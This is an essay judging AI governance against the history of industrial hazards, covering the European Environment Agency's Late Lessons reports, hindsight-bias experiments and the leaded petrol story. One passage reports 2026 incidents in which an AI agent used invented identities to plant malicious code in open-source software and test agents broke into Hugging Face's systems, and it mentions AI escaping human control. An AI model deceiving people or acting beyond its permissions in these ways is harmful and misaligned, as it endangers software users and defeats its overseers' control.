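# Judging AI development by the history of chemical and drug disasters

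## What the hindsight critique says and why it is applied to AI

Historians of industrial hazards such as asbestos, leaded petrol and the sedative thalidomide often conclude that somebody gave a credible warning early and that the companies and governments responsible acted on it late. The hindsight critique is the judgement, made after the harm has come to light, that those in charge of a technology should have acted earlier. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to the companies that build AI systems and to the governments that regulate them. Most of the harm these writers fear has not happened, so they have to argue that today's warnings resemble the ones that proved right.

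### The two European reports

The fullest version of the critique comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 report by the European Environment Agency. The agency is a European Union body that gives policymakers environmental information. The report's editors commissioned fourteen case studies, including asbestos, benzene, mad cow disease (BSE) and the collapse of fish stocks. They chose hazards whose effects scientists by then understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them.

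Each author had to answer four questions. When did the first credible scientific early warning appear? What did regulators and others do or fail to do about it, and when? What were the costs and benefits of those choices, and who bore the costs and who received the benefits? What can later decision-makers learn? In this literature, an early warning is the first credible sign or argument that a product may cause serious harm.

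Asbestos is the model case. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had injured people who breathed it and that its particles looked jagged under a microscope, like broken glass. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos. The response lag, the time between the first early warning and effective restriction, was therefore a hundred years, though it would be shorter if counted to the first partial controls. Asbestos also has a long latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of its harm. Asbestos disease appears decades after exposure, compared with hours for cholera. In 2001, about 3,000 people a year were dying of asbestos disease in the United Kingdom, and 250,000 to 400,000 more asbestos cancers were expected in western Europe over 35 years from past exposure.

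The editors wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times" rather than "the luxury of hindsight". This was hard to do because every author knew the outcome, and many had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote on the gases that destroy ozone, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, who wrote on asbestos, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The editors disclosed these connections. Such people know better than most what specialists were reading at the time, but they also have some reason to remember their own side's warnings as clear. Psychologists have tested by experiment whether people can set aside a known outcome when asked to.

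*Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together the European Environment Agency's cases, found that responses lagged by many years or decades, and in some cases by more than a century. Researchers had shown by 1897 that benzene was a powerful bone marrow poison, but significant progress in restricting the damage came only in the 1960s and 1970s. Sometimes nobody knew of the danger, but the chapter also found "institutional ignorance" in most of the cases, meaning that the relevant facts existed somewhere in society but did not reach the people deciding. Officials also sometimes failed to investigate. Veterinarians identified BSE in British cattle in 1986, and the government took the position that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did.

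Most of the authors could not answer the third question, on costs and benefits. The editors called it the hardest of the four, partly because the authors were mainly technical experts and partly because the editors saw no credible way to reduce the gains and losses of different groups to one figure. The cases document what delay did to the people exposed, often in detail, but contain much less about what would have been lost through earlier restriction. This leaves the critique incomplete, because a full judgement that someone should have acted sooner needs both.

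The twelve lessons are mostly advice to find out more. Regulators should allow for effects nobody has thought of, monitor health and the environment over long periods, look for blind spots within and between scientific disciplines, and check how people use a product outside the laboratory. They should examine a product's claimed benefits as closely as its risks, compare it with alternatives, listen to workers and local residents, take account of different groups' values, stay independent of interested parties, and remove institutional obstacles to learning. The twelfth lesson is instead to avoid "paralysis by analysis" and act once there are reasonable grounds for concern. How much evidence makes a concern reasonable is decided case by case, and most of the later argument is about this question.

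A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added lead in petrol, mercury, the pesticide DDT and other older hazards, along with newer technologies such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops. Contributors worked from seven questions instead of four. The editors concluded from nine histories of health hazards, more bluntly than in 2001, that there had been more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action and that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive. David Gee, in his chapter *More or less precaution?*, counted only five precautionary actions among the 34 case studies in both volumes. The chapter also includes a caution from two other contributors that blaming business with hindsight may not always be constructive.

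### False alarms, precaution and ignorance

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) describes all its cases as false negatives, meaning real hazards, such as asbestos, on which nobody took timely action. A false positive is a restriction on a suspected hazard that later proved not to exist. The editors looked for false positives but found none they thought suitable, though one candidate was the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea.

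To reduce false negatives, the European Environment Agency recommends the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted a version of it, limited to cost-effective measures, in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The agency illustrates the principle with the London cholera outbreak of 1854. The physician John Snow noticed that the victims had drunk from one pump in Broad Street, and on 7 September he recommended taking it out of use. The authorities removed the handle the next day, although most experts rejected Snow's theory of cholera and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the responsible bacterium until thirty years later. This is an easy case for the principle because, if Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would only have inconvenienced some residents, and the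 parish could have put it back.

The European Environment Agency made a more general argument in its 2013 conclusions. Suppose a government responds to a warning with a temporary restriction and more research. If the research shows a false alarm, the government lifts the restriction, and society has lost some years of benefit. If the government instead waits and the warning proves right, the damage may be permanent. The editors concluded that it was well worth accepting more false alarms. The argument is strongest where the harm is irreversible and research can show whether the warning was right. It is weaker where delay also does permanent damage, as when patients die waiting for a useful medicine, or where no study could ever rule out the suspected harm.

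Judging what someone could have known at a given date requires distinguishing between three states of knowledge. The European Environment Agency set them out with dated examples in 2001, and Gee's chapter for the agency did so again in 2013.

| State | What people know | Example | Date given in 2001 | Date given in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible harm and its probability | Disease from asbestos | From 1965 | From 1930 |
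| Uncertainty | The possible harm, but not its probability | Antibiotics in animal feed causing resistance in humans | From 1969 | From 1965 |
| Ignorance | Neither, because nobody has thought of the outcome | Damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Before 1974 | Before 1974 |

The asbestos dates in the 2001 and 2013 tables differ by 35 years, possibly in part because the 2001 entry covers lung cancer and mesothelioma as well as other respiratory disease, while the 2013 entry just says asbestos. The choice of date matters a great deal in assigning blame, because a manufacturer in 1950 faced a known risk according to one table but not yet according to the other. According to the 2001 conclusions, some serious consequences could not have been foreseen, so a long delay in responding does not prove negligence until someone has shown what the warning covered.

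### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a structural reason why action tends to come late. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time its effects are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct afterwards.

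The agency's editors describe the second half of the dilemma as lock-in. Asbestos, CFCs and the industrial chemicals PCBs each had close to a global monopoly in their uses, which kept substitutes off the market. By 2013 the European Environment Agency had added another cause of delay. Products have often changed by the time scientists confirm a harm, and people assume that the new version is safe. Defenders of asbestos had been making that claim since 1906, blaming each generation of disease on working conditions that no longer existed. Any industry that replaces its products quickly can use the same defence, and AI companies replace theirs within months.

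Collingridge's dilemma also counts against the critics. They tend to say the failure began early, when restriction was easy, but they rely on knowledge that came later. A fair version of the critique has to show that the evidence available at the time justified acting then.

### The same argument about AI

The online essay *Regulation Works (2026)* starts with the tobacco industry, which funded research intended to create doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. It then describes the same pattern in leaded petrol, asbestos, the painkiller OxyContin, "and now social media and AI".

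*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a more developed argument. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries promoted biased science and then insisted that there was too little evidence to act. To show the similarity to the debate over AI, the paper prints three calls for caution with the subject blanked out and invites readers to guess the source. The three are a doctor's 1965 testimony to the US Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI.

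The guessing game is effective, but it proves less than it seems to, because requests for better evidence sound the same whether or not the hazard is real. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of case AI is. Casper and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the resemblance. Companies hold much of the information about their own systems and choose what to publish, so a government that waits for evidence may wait for something nobody is required to produce. They therefore propose fifteen regulatory goals, all meant to help governments identify and study AI risks.

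They also criticise people outside industry. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". But in the report he requested, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm, and drew lessons from the regulation of consumer products and energy.

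A more urgent version came from a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). The article describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an Anthropic AI agent used invented identities to try to plant malicious code in open-source software. In the other, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. Neither incident did serious harm. The article compares them to the warning signs before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger shuttle explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, and proposes a weekly government council to assess such signals. It also acknowledges the main difficulty, that ambiguous signs look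 unmistakable only after the disaster.

### Two opposed reasons for doubt

One objection is that the comparison judges AI developers and regulators too harshly, because people remember only the warnings that came true. The fourteen cases in the 2001 collection were chosen because the harm was already established. They can show how long good warnings went unheeded, but not what share of all warnings were good, since that calculation needs the false ones as well. Deane's remarks on asbestos, for instance, appeared in a report on "asbestos and other dusty trades", and an official reading it in 1898 had no way of knowing which dust would become notorious. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* places Elon Musk's warning that AI is "summoning the demon" in a tradition of fearful predictions about new technology that goes back at least to the sixteenth century. In reply, the agency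 can point to its 2013 volume, which examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false alarms.

The opposite objection is that the comparison is too lenient. The lessons of asbestos came late, but enough people survived to count the dead, find the cause and ban the material. *The Stories We Govern By (2025)* contrasts AI with nuclear power, where the US regulator revised its safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. People who fear an AI catastrophe often portray it as final, with no chance to correct the rules once a system has escaped human control. If they are right, a history of delayed correction is the wrong guide, because it assumes that correction remains possible. The same paper also gives the counterargument that most AI failures today are observable and that developers can learn from them one at a time. But a run of harmless failures is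 weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Casper and colleagues point out that Challenger flew nine successful missions before its crew died on the tenth.

The first objection is about how reliable warnings are and the second is about the harm of waiting, so a person can consistently hold both. Warnings about AI might usually be wrong, and the few correct ones might still leave no time for a late response. The cases that follow, from leaded petrol to the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, test each objection against what people knew, when they knew it, and whether they could still undo the harm.

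## The flood experiment and what knowing the outcome does to judgement

Anyone who judges an asbestos manufacturer today knows the outcome. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened, is the most obvious reason to distrust the hindsight critique. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) measured this bias in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* by asking people to judge the same precaution before or after a flood, a setting close to the historian's.

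### A drawbridge in winter

The story was loosely based on a real accident, which Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* retells. In January 1959 ice tore a freighter from its moorings on the Buffalo River. The freighter pulled another ship loose, both hit a bridge that the operators had not raised in time, and the wreckage dammed the river.

In the experiment, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Boats did not use the frozen river in winter, but ice or debris could block the water and cause a flood, so the city had to decide whether to pay an operator to be there to raise the bridge during those months. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. This follows a rule that the American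 judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

Kamin and Rachlinski compared three conditions. In the foresight condition, 25 students heard a planning committee discuss the coming winter, and decided whether to hire the operator. In the hindsight condition, 26 students heard a trial in which the owner of a flooded bakery was suing the city. The city had not hired an operator, and a barge had lodged under the bridge. They decided whether the city should have hired the operator, given what it knew at the time. The remaining 25 students heard the same trial with added instructions to resist hindsight. Actors read almost identical testimony in all three versions.

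The testimony was inconclusive. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years, though never as high as the new bridge. An engineer presented a memorandum in which the city's disaster commission had already recommended a winter operator, but the commission's own chairman attacked the engineer as over-zealous. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five cases in forty years but could not recall the specific occasions.

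Only 24% of the students in the foresight condition wanted the operator. In the two trial groups together, 57% found against the city. Most of the students in the trial groups therefore faulted the city for a choice that about three quarters of the students who didn't know about the flood had also made.

The corrective instructions made almost no difference. The share of students who found against the city was 58% without them and 56% with them. The judge had asked the students at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently, and reminded them at the end that hindsight is always 20/20. The city's lawyer had asked them to picture a winter with no flood and an operator sitting idle in a booth. But the students didn't have to write anything down, whereas participants in the earlier studies where this kind of exercise worked had to state reasons why something else might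 have happened.

The experiment was small, and the students gave their verdicts alone, without the discussion a jury would have. The settings also differed, since one was a committee meeting about spending and the other was a trial about blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the trial groups also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability, which suggests that hindsight had an effect beyond that of the courtroom setting. However, among students who voted for the operator or against the city, the average estimates were close, at 16% in foresight and 18% in hindsight. Some students may have reached a verdict first and then chosen a probability above or below 10% to match it.

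The experiment also can't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, part of the gap comes from complacency before the flood. That possibility should worry regulators, but it doesn't support a critic's claim that any reasonable official would have acted.

### People do not notice the change

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had started this line of research in 1975 with experiments on students in Israel. A medical journal later reprinted his report of them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. The students read a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the account, while others read an extra sentence giving one of four results: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one.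 Fischhoff assigned these results at random, so most of them were false. Everyone then estimated how probable each result had been, given the facts in the account.

In one group of students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff repeated the test with a riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who read an ending rated it more probable than those who read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

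The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. This may matter more for the history of hazards than the shift in probabilities, because historians have to choose which documents to quote. Fischhoff cites Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". The European Environment Agency's contributors already knew which hazard to look for when they searched old files for the first early warning.

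Fischhoff then gave new students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, hardly better than those of students who had not been asked to ignore the ending. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who did not know the ending, their guesses were 8.7 points too high, so they overestimated how much those people had foreseen.

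People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how probable various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they had actually given. This is a reason to be cautious about memoirs and late testimony in any hazard case, whether from the company or from the people who warned it.

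### How well the finding holds up

Fischhoff's groups were small, often fewer than twenty students for each ending, and attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) used 890 participants to repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also used 608 participants to repeat a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on judgements about the future, and found an effect of 0.40.

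Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same test of ignoring the ending in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not, though they did find a small effect of 0.12 in an exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons. The FORRT atlas of replications, in its entry on Fischhoff (1975), lists another failed replication by Pinto in 2024. The result it quotes is almost word for word the one in the Brazilian paper, so it may not be an independent study.

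In his own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis and patent disputes. He writes that warning people about it has no discernible effect, which agrees with the failed instructions in the flood trial. He adds that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work better.

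The size of the effect depends a great deal on the case. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, reports that two large statistical summaries of the research called the effect "small" and "small to medium". One of them estimated that hindsight might change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, at least on unfamiliar tasks. Wittlin also collects experiments in which people judged a defendant with or without knowing the result:

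| Case | Who judged | Critical without knowing the outcome | Critical after learning of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| City without a winter bridge operator | Students | 24% | 57% |
| Railway running on hazardous track | Mock jurors | 33% | 67% |
| Railway running on hazardous track | Judges | 15% | 25% |
| Therapist whose patient turned violent | Mock jurors | 9% | 24% |

Learning the outcome changed the majority verdict on the bridge and among the mock jurors on the railway, where opinion was already divided. Most people still excused the therapist after learning of the violence. Hindsight is therefore a serious objection to condemning someone on thin or disputed evidence, such as a single inspector's report, but a much weaker one when the evidence at the time was overwhelming.

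Expertise may slightly reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. In the railway study, the difference among the judges was not statistically significant. In another study, about 900 judges were no more likely to approve a police search when they knew it had succeeded. But in a third, federal magistrate judges who knew the result of an appeal overestimated how well they could have predicted it.

### A bad result and a bad decision

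Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when everyone agrees on how probable that result was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to participants, along with their results. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but the results still affected how they rated the thinking behind the decisions.

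Their first experiment had only twenty participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Participants read about a 55-year-old man with heart pain who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. Either he or his doctor decided to go ahead. Participants rated this decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded than when it failed. Among those who said the result should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

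Since the story gave the risk as 8%, participants didn't need to estimate it from the result. In practice the two biases often occur together. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to separate them in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a farmer housed fruit pickers beside a river that had flooded two years before, and she spent the money for flood protection on new kitchens. People who read that a flood then killed a worker and two children thought a flood had been more likely and blamed the farmer more than people who read that the river stayed low. They blamed her more mostly because they thought the risk had been higher, but their wish to punish her depended largely on the deaths themselves.

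The number of victims of asbestos or thalidomide can therefore bias a verdict in two ways. It can make the danger look more obvious than it was, and it can make people want to punish a decision regardless of how obvious the danger was.

### The accident as evidence

However, an accident is also evidence of how dangerous something was, and a judge who ignored it would be making a mistake. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth agree, and give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If that draw is blue, it is right to conclude that blue was somewhat more probable than 50% all along. But they object that in real life people often just make the past look less surprising.

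Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far the revision should go. Suppose that 10% of chemical plants are unsafe, and that in a given period 20% of unsafe plants and 1% of safe ones have an accident. Among 1,000 plants, 20 of the 100 unsafe ones and 9 of the 900 safe ones have an accident. So 20 of the 29 plants with accidents were unsafe, which means an accident raises the chance that a plant was unsafe from 10% to about 69%.

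In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds after the accident = odds before × (chance of an accident if unsafe ÷ chance if safe) = 1/9 × 20 = 20/9

The same figures show how far an accident should raise the estimated risk. Before the accident, the best estimate of the risk at a randomly chosen plant was 2.9%. Afterwards, the best estimate of what the risk at this plant had been is about 14%, because there is a 69% chance that its risk was 20% and a 31% chance that it was 1%. That increase is reasonable, but a risk of 14% is far too low to conclude that the accident was bound to happen. If accidents were only twice as common at unsafe plants as at safe ones, an accident would raise the chance that the plant was unsafe from 10% to just 18%.

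In the flood experiment, the two most common estimates of the yearly flood risk were 5% and 15%. A student who thought these equally likely would put the average risk at 10%, exactly at the threshold. A flood is three times as likely under the higher estimate, so after the flood that student should give the higher estimate a 75% probability, which raises the average to 12.5%. This modest and correct revision would be enough to turn the verdict against the city.

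However, the judge in the trial had asked how large the risk appeared from the information the city had when it decided. The philosopher Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that the outcome is relevant even to that question. People there at the time usually had evidence that a short case file leaves out, and since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, the outcome suggests what the missing evidence was like. Outsiders who have all the evidence may still misread it. Hedden imagines an analyst who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two formulas is right. One gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer and the other gives 0.1%. If the person then develops the cancer, the analyst has good reason to think that the first formula is correct, and so that the data had pointed to the danger from the start.

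Hedden admits that this defence is partial, since people may revise more than the evidence warrants. Kneer and Skoczeń found signs that they do. The outcome had much less effect when the same participants judged both the harmless and the harmful version of a story and could compare them, which suggests that people don't fully endorse their own reaction once they notice it. Wittlin accepts that outcomes can be evidence of what someone should have foreseen, but thinks it is always irrational to be mistaken about one's own earlier view. The online essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* defends even this mistake in people who were unsure what they thought and who trust their own judgement.

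The most important limit for the hindsight critique is that outcomes can help answer only some kinds of question. Wittlin gives the example of a father who bets half of his children's savings on black at roulette. Everyone can calculate that he had a 52.6% chance of losing, so nobody learns from the result whether the bet was prudent. The deaths from asbestos prove that it was dangerous, but they are only weak evidence about what a particular manufacturer could have known in 1930, and no evidence about how much risk a society should have accepted in exchange for fireproofing.

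### How to judge a past decision fairly

Dated documents are the best remedy, because they can show what people knew without any inference from the outcome. Wittlin argues more generally that an outcome is most useful as evidence when nothing better is available. Kneer and Skoczeń found that the most effective correction was to have an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand. Dated trial results, such as those for the painkiller Vioxx, can help a historian in a similar way. Recorded forecasts about AI will make this easier still.

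The documents have to include the ones that turned out not to matter. In the flood experiment, the disaster commission's memorandum listed car accidents and boat collisions at the bridge as well as flooding, and a historian who quoted only the lines on flooding would make the city look far more careless. A historian also has to ask what else people feared at the time, how strong the evidence for each fear was, and what it would have cost to act on all of them. If Duluth had faced twenty separate hazards, each with a 5% yearly chance of doing $1 million of damage and each costing $100,000 a year to prevent, guarding against all of them would have cost $2 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. Without that spending, at least one hazard would have struck in most years, and the files would have contained a memorandum warning of it.

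The critic then has to judge the decision separately from its result, since sound and reckless decisions can both end well or badly. Learned Hand's rule helps if the critic uses the probability, the harm and the burden of the precaution as they appeared at the time. The standard should also cover what people could have found out with little effort or expense. British officials, for example, had no evidence that cows could pass BSE to their calves, but they had not yet commissioned the research. Before reaching a verdict, it also helps to write down how the same facts could have led to a different outcome, the exercise that has reduced hindsight bias most reliably.

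Sometimes the records are missing because the accused party withheld them. The old legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") addresses this problem by allowing a jury to infer negligence from certain accidents alone, such as a surgical sponge left inside a patient. Courts developed it when injured people could not obtain the other side's evidence, and it put pressure on defendants to produce what they had. A historian can reasonably draw the same inference about a company that ran the only studies of its product and did not publish them.

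## Leaded petrol and evidence held by the producer

For about forty years, the makers of leaded petrol paid for nearly all the research on whether it harmed the public. The first arguments about the fuel's safety took place in letters, newspapers and a public conference, so historians can check what people knew at the time without inferring it from the outcome.

### The additive and the deaths at Bayway

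In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, a fault in how fuel burns that kept engineers from building more efficient engines. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous and builds up in the body. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) lists four scientists who warned GM privately before it sold the additive. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked on the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison".

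The US Public Health Service also received a warning in October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told it that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. That December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered the danger. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Midgley replied that GM had thought about it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Sales began in February 1923, and a month later Midgley calculated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

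GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to the exhaust. The Bureau agreed to send its drafts for "comments, criticism and approval" to the Ethyl Corporation, which GM, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont created in 1924 to sell the additive. The Bureau's staff also agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters.

In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within days. Men had already died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. One expert counted between 11 and 15 deaths by the following spring, while Kovarik's figures total at least 19. The Bureau of Mines published the results of its animal tests on 31 October, during the scandal, and called the danger to the public "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on workplace lead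 poisoning, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales.

### One day in May 1925

Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record that he opened by telling delegates that no federal law would let his service restrict the additive, even if they found it harmful.

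Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, gave the most specific warning. He had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about 1 part in 10,000 of air, and he calculated that exhaust from leaded petrol would contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. Someone who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of street air in ten hours would take in nearly half a litre of carbon monoxide and roughly half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. He assumed all the lead left the engine, though he admitted some would stick in the muffler.

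Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year. He wasn't certain that this would poison anyone, but he thought somebody should first prove that it would not. Hamilton pointed out that an employer can supervise a factory, and asked, "But how are you going to control the whole country?" She also cited a precedent from the First World War, when British aircraft makers used a toxic varnish on wings. After twelve deaths, chemists there found a substitute, although the country badly needed planes.

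Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the Ethyl Corporation, replied that the company would stop distribution "from that moment" if anyone could show an actual hazard to the public, but that it would not give up so useful a product because of opinions. Frank Howard, also of Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, at a time when the government was worried about running out of oil. Health officers in Ohio reported that they had questioned filling-station workers and found none who were ill, and a naval officer said that his service had used large quantities without trouble. But the public had been exposed for little more than two years, and lead poisoning can take longer than that to appear.

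The scientific evidence presented that day was poor. Kehoe's untreated animals had absorbed lead because his staff had stored returned cans of the additive in the same room. His chemists had also found lead in men with no known exposure. Aub replied that he found none in normal people when he used modern methods.

The delegates first considered a resolution to stop sales until a committee of experts had reported. Howard said his company was inclined to agree, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference making the demand. In the final resolution, the delegates only endorsed the company's own temporary suspension. They also called for an inquiry paid for entirely from public funds, with its results going to a second public conference that would include workers' representatives.

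### Forty years of company research

The committee examined 252 drivers, garage hands and other workers over seven months. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel. But it warned that longer exposure might harm susceptible people, and said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

Sales resumed in June, and the public investigation lapsed. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how the Public Health Service accepted Kehoe's advice to leave further studies to the industry. Ethyl, GM and DuPont gave $130,000 to set up a laboratory in Cincinnati, which Kehoe ran while serving as Ethyl's medical director. He theorized that everyone naturally carries some lead, that the body gets rid of as much as it takes in, and that lead is harmless below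 a threshold far above the public's exposure. When critics said that his comparison groups had been exposed too, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well.

Nriagu explains why Kehoe's promise carried so little risk for Ethyl. Critics had to prove that lead was harmful, while the company paid for most of the research that might have proved it. If lead was dangerous, proof would take decades, and the public would bear the damage in the meantime.

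Clair Patterson, a geochemist, was measuring lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair contaminated his samples. He developed much stricter methods to keep it out. In 1965 he published an estimate that Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as people would naturally have. Kehoe had found lead everywhere and taken it to be natural, but Patterson showed that typical levels were mostly pollution. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson repeated his case to a Senate committee in 1966, and Kovarik writes that he lost his research funding because of his stand.

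In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, later a co-author of the European Environment Agency's account, collected milk teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. Teeth record past lead exposure better than blood does. Needleman and his colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, after allowing for social background.

The phase-out began partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers had chosen as their way to make the large cuts in other exhaust gases required by the Clean Air Act of 1970. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in lead, to start in 1975. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but in 1976 the full appeals court reversed the decision, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. By 1986 the agency had cut the permitted lead to a twentieth of the 1973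 average. The average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, reports that the early part of this decline closely followed the fall in lead use.

### Correcting for hindsight

The warnings of 1925 look more accurate in hindsight than they were. Henderson's estimate implies at least 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of street air. Late that year Reid Hunt, a member of the committee, made a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms, using an Ethyl test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. In the 1960s, when there was far more traffic, Patterson put the level in American cities at above 1 microgram. Henderson's estimate was probably much too high and Hunt's much too low.

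The critics were also partly wrong about who would suffer. They talked mostly about recognisable poisoning among garage workers, drivers and people on crowded streets. Needleman documented harm to children's learning at lead levels that produced no obvious symptoms.

Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, made a version of the argument that officials cannot act on every warning. A week before the conference, he wrote privately that he could agree with a colleague who wanted lead kept away from the public, but that the same reasoning would apply to "the thousand and one other poisons" of modern life.

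The critique largely holds despite this. In their public warning, experts named the substance, how it would reach people and roughly how much of it there would be. They gave the warning when leaded petrol had been on sale for two years and most motorists did not yet use it. Believing them required no new theory, since lead was already among the best-known industrial poisons. Collingridge's problem of lock-in hardly applied, because the company had stopped sales and had to decide whether to restart them.

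Alternatives also existed. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on a fuel blend containing 30% alcohol and praised its "tremendous advantages". By April 1925 he was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that would do the job. He had a real objection to alcohol, which he thought would cost two dollars a gallon to make from farm waste. But the Ford Motor Company told a committee member in 1925 that the price was reportedly 10 to 20 cents. An honest inquiry could have compared these estimates, but the conference did not.

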